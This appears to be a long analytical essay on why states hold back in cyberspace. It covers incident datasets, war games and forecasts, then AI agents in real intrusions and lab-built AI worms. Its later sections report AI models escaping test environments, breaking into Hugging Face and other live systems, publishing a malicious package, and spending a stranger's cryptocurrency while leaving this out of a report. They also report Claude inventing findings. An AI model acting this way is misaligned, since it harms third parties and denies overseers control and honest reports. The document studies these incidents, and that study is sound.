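The criteria are about carelessness, so an intruder could satisfy most of them while preparing to turn off a city's water. American agencies accuse Volt Typhoon, a group working for China, of entering civilian infrastructure to disrupt it in a future crisis. The US Department of Justice lists Volt Typhoon among the Chinese and Russian groups that the government has carried out technical operations against.

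The argument that this crosses a line rests on which systems the hackers chose to enter. A water utility, unlike a foreign ministry, holds few secrets that a rival would want. Interface treats Volt Typhoon as more aggressive than political espionage, though still short of armed conflict. It regards intrusions into power grids as irresponsible in themselves, because a failure there would harm civilians almost at once. It adds that the longer such access lasts, the more likely it is that criminals or another state will find and use it. Malware built for industrial equipment, or designed so that operators can add a wiper, is further evidence of a plan to disrupt, and the intruder's intent is much less certain when neither is present.

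China denies accusations of this kind. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), which concerned a different campaign, Salt Typhoon, the spokesman replied that China opposes both hacking and politically motivated disinformation. A month earlier, in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025), its spokesman had treated a Chinese industry association's report as fresh evidence of American cyberattacks. The association claimed that foreign state-level groups had attacked important Chinese institutions more than 600 times in 2024 and had got into critical infrastructure.

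These claims come from an interested party, but one of Interface's examples gives them some support. Someone placed malware in parts of Russia's power grid, for use under certain conditions connected with election interference. Interface does not name who did it, though the mention of elections suggests the United States. An American official could answer that a threat tied to one specific act is a form of deterrence and that Volt Typhoon made no such conditional threat, though Russians who depend on that grid for heating might still feel threatened.

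If both sides do it, prepositioning looks more like an accepted practice that each side condemns in the other. It also complicates a hopeful finding. All the major cyber powers had endorsed statements against attacking one another's critical infrastructure, which Mazarr and colleagues considered the best sign of an emerging norm. A state can honor those statements while preparing for such an attack, because the UN norm concerns damaging or impairing infrastructure and does not mention secret access. Unused access even counts as restraint, though the state may only be saving it for a war.

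### A limit on payloads

This record contains little evidence of a tacit limit on self-spreading programs as such. Hackers working for China and Russia have released worms that crossed borders, and at least one Chinese group was still developing them in 2025. Officials complained about the campaigns' breadth and recklessness and the back doors they left open, but did not object to the copying in the PlugX case, where they had the best opportunity to do so.

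A limit on destructive worms fits these cases better. PlugX's operators could have sent a wiper to tens of thousands of machines. This would have taken little effort, since Sekoia's own cleaning program needed only six replies from the server to install and run. Nobody has reported that the operators tried, and lack of ability does not explain why they held back. But a spy gains nothing by wiping the computers he is reading, and China was not at war with the 170 countries concerned. The cases are consistent with a rule against destructive worms but give little reason to think that anyone was following one.

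Such a limit would also be harder to verify than the rule against all self-spreading weapons that Schelling's argument supports. Spies use worms too, so a government that finds a worm with a back door on its computers has to guess what the operators intend to send through it. A rival could keep to the limit for years and then break it with one command, and the victim would find out only when its machines stopped working.

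## What datasets, surveys and war games show about restraint

The operations described so far are those that investigators found and thought worth writing up, which may make state hacking look more dramatic than it usually is. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by counting incidents, surveying the public, and putting officials and students through simulated crises. Much of this work finds that people hold back in cyberspace. But it covers two kinds of restraint, not starting a harmful operation and not retaliating after one, and most of the experiments concern the second, while the puzzle about worms is mainly about the first.

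### Counting incidents between rivals

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness have been counting cyber incidents between rival states for more than a decade. In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (2018), they complained that exaggerated claims based on few observations were drowning out moderate ones. Benjamin Jensen and others later helped them expand their Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (a dyad here is a pair of rival states). The second version contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*.

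The dataset includes an incident if it happened between two active rivals and public sources attribute it to a government. Researchers look for a news article and a technical report on each incident, and the team leaders check the entries. The team leaves out ordinary crime and counts each operation once, however many attacks it involved.

Spying makes up 61 percent of the incidents, simple disruption 28 percent, and more serious damage to systems 10.7 percent. The team also rates severity from one (probing a network) to ten (mass death). It has placed 115 incidents at level four, few at five or six, and none higher. The target made a concession in only 2.8 percent of cases.

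The team's 2022 summary gives no rate of escalation and leaves that question to other researchers. A War on the Rocks article reviewing both sides' arguments acknowledges that no cyber conflict has yet grown into a conventional war. Albania came fairly close in 2022, when its government considered invoking NATO's Article 5 after destructive Iranian cyberattacks, but it expelled Iranian diplomats instead.

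The dataset omits operations that nobody discovered or publicly attributed. It contains more American operations than earlier collections did, but only those that became public, and US Army Cyber Command helped build it. Victims notice a wiper, but successful spying may never be discovered, so the true share of destructive incidents is probably below 10.7 percent. The dataset also excludes attacks that states planned but called off.

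The total also depends on how widely researchers look. An earlier version of the same dataset had 266 incidents. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which draws on more than 220 sources and is not limited to pairs of rivals, has 3,416 for 2000 to 2024, nearly eight times as many as the current version of that dataset. Any percentage of incidents that turn violent would change with the total. The upper limit on severity is more reliable, because governments could hardly hide a cyberattack that killed thousands. But a norm, fear, lack of ability, or a preference for spying could each explain that limit.

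### Would the public hit back?

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran a survey experiment in which randomly assigned groups of Americans read about attacks on the United States that had the same consequences but used different means. Respondents were less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack, even one that had killed thousands, according to Good Authority, a political science site.

*Responding to Uncertainty*, a later survey study, notes that people react psychologically to cyberterrorism much as they do to ordinary terrorism, so it is hard to argue that the public is more patient after cyberattacks simply because they are less frightening. It proposes instead that support for retaliation depends most on how covert the attack was, meaning how sure the victim is of the culprit and how soon it finds out. If so, much of the public's patience comes from how slowly and uncertainly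 governments usually identify attackers. Britain and the United States took more than seven months to blame Russia for NotPetya. The public might be much angrier at a state that openly claimed a worm on the day of its release.

Leal and Musgrave (2023) varied several features of an attack at once and found that Americans favour retaliation in kind, but are willing to go further as economic damage and deaths rise. This is compatible with Kreps and Schneider's result, since people may demand more harm before they support force against a hacker and still support it once the harm is great enough. All three studies measured attitudes to retaliation, though, and a government deciding whether to release a worm faces a different choice.

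### What players do in imaginary crises

War games come closer to testing restraint, because players can choose to attack first. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares six games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch cyberattacks, and many said that a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war.

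No American team retaliated for a cyberattack in any of the games, although the organisers told the players who had attacked them. Schneider suggested that the United States can safely ignore such attacks because its conventional forces are so strong. Players may also have extended their horror of nuclear weapons to cyberattacks, which the military had taught them to call "strategic". Or perhaps a cyberattack doesn't provoke the gut reaction that a bomb does. In the sixth game, however, one risk-loving leader hacked early and widely and then launched a large conventional offensive, so this restraint should not be treated as fixed.

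A later series of war games was a randomised experiment. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) analysed 115 teams with 580 players, about 71 percent of them American. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country whose equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour had seized a border region. Some teams had an exploit that could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, some were told that the neighbour had such an exploit against them, some were in both positions, and some were in neither. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

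In the first scenario, 45 percent of the teams that had only the exploit used it, as did roughly half that share of the teams that also had the weakness. In the second, the shares rose to 82 and 92 percent, respectively. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans. Teams used nuclear weapons in 9 percent of the second-round games, and all of those teams had the exploit.

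The weakness had the opposite effect. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second thought it led to more nuclear restraint. Several doubted that their own missiles would work. The researchers had described the exploit and the weakness in nearly identical, hedged language, yet players worried about their defences and trusted their weapon. If governments think the same way, they will be more careful when they doubt their defences than when they only have reason to doubt their worm. The weakness also created risks, because some teams responded to it by giving launch authority to junior commanders or to machines.

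These players were much more willing to use cyberattacks than the players in Schneider's earlier games. Even in the milder scenario, 40 percent of the games included cyberattacks on military targets and 30 percent included attacks on civilian ones. Players often called cyberattacks the less escalatory option, whereas the earlier players had feared that cyberattacks would start a nuclear war. The two sets of games had different players, rules and scenarios, so the results do not establish that attitudes changed, but they suggest that reluctance to use cyber weapons is not a settled habit. A related article, *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2022), found that cyber operations had little effect on how violent the crises became. Players used them mostly to shape public opinion before a war and to support their forces during one.

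Other games had similar results on escalation. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations can offer leaders a way out of a confrontation. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a game in which only 18 percent of respondents preferred escalatory cyberattacks. This restraint toward foreign rivals did not extend to domestic opponents. In the game's second round, about conflict inside a weak and corrupt state, players who ran the government tended to use their hackers against the opposition.

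Fear of punishment is hard to study in real life because a threat that works prevents the attack researchers would otherwise observe. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) studies it with a game called Tantalus, in which each player chose an action, saw any threats from other players, and could change course before acting. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats stopped planned cyber operations about as often as planned conventional attacks. But players threatened those planning cyber operations far less often, apparently because they regarded such operations as inevitable. Fear of punishment could therefore restrain states, but states may not be creating much of it. Threats of cyber retaliation also deterred players less than nuclear threats did.

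An obvious weakness of war games is that nobody dies. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, the players also faced no live opponent, and the exploit was more powerful than any a real state is likely to have. Players in these games never had to consider a weapon that might spread back to their own hospitals.

### Four competing accounts

The best-known explanations for the quiet record only partly match the reasons given earlier (a norm, fear, lack of ability, and a better use for the tools).

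Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) argues that cyber operations are difficult to use well. Hackers have to stay hidden while exploiting flaws in systems that other people own and can change. They want speed, intensity and control, but improving one tends to worsen the others. Learning a target well enough to damage it precisely takes a long time, and operators who hurry or want a very large effect risk losing control. For example, Stuxnet's makers needed inside information and a replica of the target to achieve precision. NotPetya did enormous damage, but its makers lost control of it.

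On this account, states release few worms because worms are rarely worth using. But a trade-off restrains only those who care about what they are giving up. Sandworm accepted the loss of control in 2017, and North Korea seems to have cared little about where WannaCry went, so the trilemma explains why such weapons disappoint better than it explains why nobody has tried again. A defender of Maschmeyer can reply that even a ruthless government wants a particular result, and that a Russia trying to weaken Ukraine gains nothing from wiping computers at Rosneft. The 2.8 percent rate of concessions is consistent with this reply, because it suggests that hacking seldom gets states what they want.

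Monica Kaminska, who co-wrote the study of Stuxnet's limits, puts more weight on uncertainty. *Restraint under Conditions of Uncertainty* (2021) examines why the United States tolerates so many cyberattacks. Officials often can't be sure what the attacker intended, what effect their own reply would have, or how the other side would interpret it, so they choose a mild response. Players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* who doubted their own defences behaved similarly.

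The players in Schneider's earlier war games knew exactly who had attacked them and still did not retaliate, so uncertainty about the attacker cannot explain their restraint. Kaminska's argument that uncertainty encourages restraint could still hold if the important doubts are about what happens next, and those players did constantly discuss escalation. The argument is harder to reconcile with the teams that had an exploit and ignored such doubts, because uncertainty restrains only people who notice it.

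Fischerkeller and Harknett's idea of a tacitly agreed competition below the threshold of war fits the incident data quite well. If only weakness or fear restrained rivals, we might expect them to do very little, but the dataset contains hundreds of operations clustered below a certain level of severity.

Severe attacks might also be rare because they are hard to carry out, or because nobody has yet had a strong enough reason for one. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) argues that hacking has worked as a pressure-release valve because the decades since the Cold War have been fairly calm, and that its effect on stability could change quickly in a crisis. Defenders of the theory can fairly answer that the boundary between competition and war was never supposed to hold once war had begun. But a limit that fails in wartime is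 much less useful, since that is when a state is most likely to want a destructive worm.

The most hopeful reading is that an implicit norm is emerging. The major powers have made shared statements on critical infrastructure, and Mazarr and colleagues point out that the United States, Russia and China each have legitimate reasons to want some limits, so a norm could take hold without much goodwill among them.

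Yet the same study finds no consensus on the exact content of the rules and describes the major powers as acting largely with impunity. In the war games, most teams that could hack the systems controlling nuclear weapons did so once the crisis was serious, though nuclear experts might have expected the strong norm against using the weapons to cover hacking those systems too. Supporters of a cyber norm could point out that the nuclear norm itself remained strong in the same games. Only a small minority of teams launched nuclear weapons after an invasion, and one group "overruled and impeached" a leader who wanted to. Norms like that took decades to form, and states have had destructive worms for a much shorter time. A cyber norm could therefore be emerging, but the short history is not evidence that one exists.

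### Who would release a worm if they could?

Halstead and Righetti asked about actors' willingness separately from their ability. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The first round ran in July and August 2025. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, asked, for each type of actor, how likely it was that at least one would be willing within a year to launch a worm that damages data on many machines, if it were able to. They compared the answers with their own estimates.

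| Type of actor | Authors | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hackers | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The strongest states, such as the US, China and Russia | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The estimates for hobbyists are high mostly because there are about a million hobbyists and only one has to be willing. For the strongest states, of which there are about five, the experts' estimates and the paper's own differ by a factor of more than ten.

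The 35 percent figure deserves little weight. Only four experts and thirteen forecasters answered that round, and the median of four answers is the midpoint of the middle two, so one person could have moved it a long way. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. Participants read a 16-page summary that left out the study's own estimates, which avoided steering them, but they could not discuss their reasons with one another. Individual answers for most types of actor ranged from nearly zero to more than 60 percent.

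The authors also have little confidence in their 3 percent estimate, which they based partly on NotPetya and partly on the chance of war. Forecasting platforms put the yearly risk of war between the strongest states at 0.4 to 4 percent. If 20 to 50 percent of such wars led to a destructive worm, the yearly risk of a worm from war would be about 0.1 to 2 percent. The estimate thus assumes that these states have little reason to release a worm in peacetime, which could be true without any norm against it.

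### How much the silence proves

If the strongest states' rate of about 4 percent a year (one worm, NotPetya, in the 26 years from 1998 to 2023) did not change after 2017, each year would have a 0.96 chance of passing without another such worm. The chance of none in the nine and a half years from mid-2017 to the end of 2026 would be 0.96 to the power of 9.5, or about 0.7. A gap that long would therefore be likely even if no government had learned anything from NotPetya.

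The silence is therefore only weak evidence that anything has changed. Someone who first thought "nothing changed" and "no state will ever do this again" equally likely should now favour the second by about 60 to 40. If the chance of another such event is still 4 percent a year, the silence would have to last more than seventy years before its probability fell below one in twenty.

The quiet period would be stronger evidence if the starting rate were higher. At 20 percent a year, the chance of nine and a half years without such a worm would be only about 0.1, but that rate implies roughly five worms in 26 years, and there was one. The 4 percent figure is slightly too low for this test because the 26 years include part of the quiet period being tested. Counting only the years up to NotPetya gives a rate of about 5 percent and a 0.6 chance of the same quiet period. Including the smaller worms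 attributed to Russia (Bad Rabbit, Olympic Destroyer and HermeticWizard) would raise the rate to about 15 percent, but then there would be no quiet period to explain.

Even if a decline were real, its cause would still be unclear. Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worms since 1998, most of them made by individuals or small groups before 2005. Such worms then became rare, but a new norm among hackers is an unlikely explanation. Microsoft began regular patching in 2003, and a change to the default settings in Windows XP raised the share of up-to-date users from 5 to 90 percent. Email filters stopped most of the messages that had carried the early worms. Fear also had some effect. The criminals behind Conficker, which infected about ten million machines from 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention.

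The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the survey. If the strongest states could have released such a worm at any time in this period, and at least one of them had been willing to in 35 percent of years, the chance of nine and a half years without one would be under 2 percent. The experts may have overestimated willingness, had smaller worms in mind, or thought 2026 more dangerous than earlier years. Or they may be right about willingness, and the strongest states may have lacked a suitable exploit for much of that time.

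## AI agents in real intrusions, 2025–2026

Until recently, most ways of breaking into computer systems without a worm needed skilled people at every step, but AI agents now do much of that work. The evidence comes mainly from the companies that sell the models, which can see what their customers ask for but also have a commercial interest in how capable their products look.

### The campaign of September 2025

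In mid-September 2025 the American company Anthropic noticed that someone was using its AI model, Claude, to break into organisations in several countries. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected.

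The group built a program that split each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude at once. The operators also lied to Claude about what the work was for. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security-testing programs, so the group's own contribution was mainly the software connecting them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the volume and speed of the requests. At the peak, they came several times a second. People made the decisions listed in the right-hand column.

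| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Which organisations to attack |
| Getting in | Scanned networks, found flaws, wrote and tested exploits | Whether to use an exploit |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |

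These decisions took people little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a victim's database for two to six hours, and a person needed five to twenty minutes to approve which data to take.

Many security experts doubted Anthropic's account. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Kevin Beaumont complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let others look for the same intruders, and Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt. The Stack quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who told a worried US senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they govern.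 In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can".

The complaint about missing traces is fair and matters most for attribution. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic could easily check that the group was Chinese or worked for a state. China's foreign ministry replied that China does not support hacking. Doubts about what agents can do are weaker now, because in July 2026 OpenAI's models carried out a long intrusion that nobody had asked for. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is still imprecise, since it depends on what one counts. Claude probably made a larger share of the requests and a much smaller share of the important decisions.

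The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* stresses that people monitored the agents, checked their work and redirected them. They had good reason to, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and claimed to have discovered information that was already public.

That weakens the case for reading the human approvals as restraint. They came at the points where an operation became riskier. A cautious government would put them there, but so would an operator who merely distrusted the results. Approval also restrains an operation only if somebody sometimes refuses, and Anthropic mentions no refusals. The group met part of the supervision criterion that Adams and colleagues proposed, since Claude kept detailed records of everything it did, but the group apparently used those records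 to let one team of intruders hand over to the next.

The choice of targets is not clear evidence of restraint either. Anthropic describes theft rather than destruction, and a spy who wants information from thirty organisations gains nothing by attacking others. The operators may therefore have attacked far fewer organisations than the tens of thousands hit in the Exchange campaign without holding back. At one technology company, they had Claude pick out proprietary information. If that company was American and the theft served a Chinese competitor, it broke the pledge that Xi made to Obama in 2015, but Anthropic doesn't report whether either was the case.

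### State users a year later

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The clearest state case involves GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the SVR hackers behind the SolarWinds breach. This time the company published indicators of compromise.

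The group targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Its agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Detecting an attacker's tools used to slow the attacker down because people had to build new ones, but this group had automated that work.

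GTG-20006 was less selective than the SolarWinds hackers. It tampered with at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, redirecting connected guests' traffic to its own servers whether or not those guests interested Russian intelligence. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Automation may be part of the reason. Anthropic observes that it makes previously marginal targets worth attacking, and a spy who can have an AI sort stolen data has less reason to be selective about what to steal. Some of the restraint in earlier spying may have been due only to a shortage of analysts.

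A shortage of exploits may be easing too. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates in Hunan province, whose agents searched for flaws in network equipment around the clock. Anthropic calls the group's work espionage but names no state body behind it. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in a month. These were not elite exploits in Halstead and Righetti's sense, since network appliances are far less common than Windows computers. Still, if a group like this can run such a search, a well-funded intelligence agency presumably can.

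AI agents' autonomy has grown unevenly. In 2025 people approved each escalation. By 2026 some criminals, and one French-speaking political activist working alone, were letting agents scout, break in and steal from several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision. The Russian spies gave their agents less freedom. A person made each targeting decision, although scheduled jobs automatically renewed stolen logins and copied victims' cloud files. Anthropic adds that several of the worst break-ins came from operations that a person directed at every step, so more autonomy has not always meant more harm.

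Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware in live operations that used AI to change its behaviour as it ran. The 2026 edition found that in the last quarter of 2025, AI made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, malware development and tricking people into giving access. Later in 2026, Google for the first time identified an exploit that it believes was developed with AI, targeting a previously unknown flaw. The user was a criminal, not a state, and planned a wide-scale attack that Google thinks it may have prevented. Google also reports that groups linked to China and North Korea use AI to look for flaws.

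OpenAI has published much less about state hacking. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions Chinese-language accounts that wanted help with phishing and malware. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are about scams and covert influence campaigns, one of them Chinese. State hackers may prefer other companies' models. They may also divide the work. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that one operation can use different models at different points, in which case no single company sees all of it.

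None of these companies has described a state-run agent that copied itself from one machine to the next. In Anthropic's cases, the model ran on servers that the intruders did not control and sent commands to the victims' machines. The intruders could use the agent inside a network but could not leave it there to run by itself, and they lost it when Anthropic closed their accounts. Criminals got around this for a while with stolen customer accounts, and the French-speaking activist ran a whole month's campaign that way. An AI worm that carried an open-weight model, like some that researchers have built in laboratories, would not need such accounts and would leave no trace in any AI company's records. The absence of such a worm from company reports is therefore weak evidence that no state has tried one. No victim has reported one either, which is stronger evidence.

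### What governments say they will do

In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026), the White House promises rapid adoption of agentic AI to "securely scale network defense and disruption". "Disruption" probably covers attacks abroad as well as removing intruders from American networks, because the strategy also promises to use the full range of defensive and offensive operations and to give private companies incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks. The White House announcement also includes the phrase "both offensive and defensive missions".

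The strategy does not mention human approval. "Securely" is the only word in the pledge that limits how the government will use agents, and it is unclear whether it means protecting bystanders or only the agents. The document is seven pages long, and Channel Dive noted that it does not explain how the government will carry it out, so the rules may be elsewhere or may not exist yet. The strategy also says that American diplomacy will ensure that agentic AI advances global stability, but not what other countries should refrain from doing.

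Existing policies on autonomous weapons do not clearly cover AI hacking agents. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but expressly excludes cyber capabilities. Britain's defence ministry committed in 2022 to "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, and China told a UN weapons conference in 2021 that such systems should stay under human control. Both statements are about weapons, and it is unclear whether a hacking agent counts as one. China is also unlikely to publish a rule on who must approve its cyberattacks while it denies carrying any out. Proposals for written rules on human authorisation exist, but no major power has announced such a rule for its own hacking agents.

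### The break-in at Hugging Face

An approval rule depends on the agent stopping to wait for approval. In July 2026, a group of agents entered a company's systems even though the people running them had never meant to attack the company.

The company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could exploit software flaws. It had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work. The test environment gave them no direct access to the internet, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its production database.

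Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from them. The models also got into four accounts on four other online services. They used one to relay traffic and one to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI has since found a few more accounts that its models had entered during other tests.

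The lasting damage seems to have been small. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but it had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials.

According to Willison (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI came forward on 21 July, and Hugging Face published a much fuller account on 27 July. OpenAI says its own security team had noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by the time the two teams made contact.

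OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible and called the incident unprecedented. It shut down the prototype, tightened its test environment, which slowed its research somewhat, and brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. But Fortune reported a week later that the company was under heavy pressure to publish more of its own account.

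OpenAI had no quarrel with Hugging Face and nothing to gain from attacking it. The usual reasons for restraint (a norm, fear, lack of ability, a better use for the tools) explain why a government decides against an attack. They had no effect here because nobody made that decision, and a tool can attack even when its operator holds back.

### Claude on the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports six runs in which Claude gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

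Three versions of Claude were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped on its own once it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

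Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Early on, it reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to go further into the company's network. Like a worm, the package reached machines that nobody had chosen, but it did not copy itself. The registry's automatic defences removed it, and Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records.

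Stuxnet's payload check, by comparison, gave the same answer every time. Mythos 5 could recognise a situation its makers had never described to it, which no fixed check can do, but it could also reason its way from the right answer to a wrong one. The research model's behaviour is more encouraging. Anthropic thinks it may be a sign that newer models respond better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

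Two of the three organisations had not noticed the incidents until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The company argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because Claude had carried out the exercise as instructed while mistaken about where it was. It said it would still approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

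The models in these tests lacked their usual safeguards, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. But an intelligence service would not want an agent that refuses to hack, so its agents would probably resemble the tested models more than the public ones. A stronger reason to doubt that a state's agents would behave this way is that a government would tell them which systems to leave alone. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about what was in bounds would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation for the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had closed off the internet by design and its models got out anyway. Human approval would not necessarily have helped, since a supervisor can approve or refuse only the steps that the agent presents.

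The problem also appeared outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that should have required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

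Anthropic described the effects as minimal and much less serious than the summer's incidents. It briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). OpenAI disclosed similar cases that month. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes models that broke into live systems when asked to look up public data, and one that spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

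All these operators were companies that eventually came forward. Hugging Face could trace what the agents had done in its systems but did not know whose they were until OpenAI said so. An intelligence service whose agent accidentally broke into a foreign hospital would have much less reason to admit it, and the hospital's government would have to guess whether the service had ordered the intrusion. Even if the service confessed and said its agent had exceeded its instructions, that would also be an easy excuse after a deliberate attack, and the victim could hardly disprove it.

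## Self-spreading AI programs in the laboratory

In 2026 three research groups built programs that could do much of what an AI worm would have to do, though in closed test environments that made this easier than it would be outside. A year earlier, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues had tested five leading AI models on 86 tasks, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's files. They found that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but that capabilities were improving rapidly.

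### How an AI worm differs from the worms of 2017

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that examines each machine it reaches, guesses at the weak points, writes an attack to suit, and tries something else if the attack fails. Unlike WannaCry and NotPetya, whose makers chose their methods of attack before release, it has no fixed exploit to patch. It might use an old software flaw on one machine and a default password on the next, so closing one route leaves the others open.

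Guan and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast with older worms. They write that patching a finite set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt a worm's spread, but NotPetya also used stolen passwords to spread to patched machines. It could not, however, look for a new way in when its exploits and passwords both failed.

The other difference is where the computing happens. An AI model needs far more computing power than an ordinary worm, usually from a GPU, the kind of chip AI models run on. A worm that relied on a commercial model would stop when the company closed the worm's account. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to run an open-weight model on the machines it infects, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. Infected machines with GPUs also do the reasoning for copies on machines without them.

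Guan and colleagues distinguish their worm from another kind, a piece of text that spreads between AI email assistants by getting each one to forward it, without breaking into any computer.

### An office network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built an imaginary company's network out of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers. The network included servers, workstations and simple connected devices, running many versions of Linux and Windows. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine, chosen from public lists of weaknesses that attackers use in practice. One was the flaw behind EternalBlue. In each of fifteen runs, they released the worm from a single machine, gave it no information about the network, and let it run for seven days without intervening.

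On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The copies made further copies, and in two of the fifteen runs the chain reached seven generations.

Individual attempts to break in were much less reliable than these totals suggest, and only 44 percent succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model picked the right weakness but wrote faulty attack code. The worm got as far as it did because when one copy gave up on a machine, another could try later and reason differently. The model was an ordinary open-weight one from 2025, small enough to run on a single GPU. Guan and colleagues credit the worm's success to the software around the model, which gave it the right information at each step.

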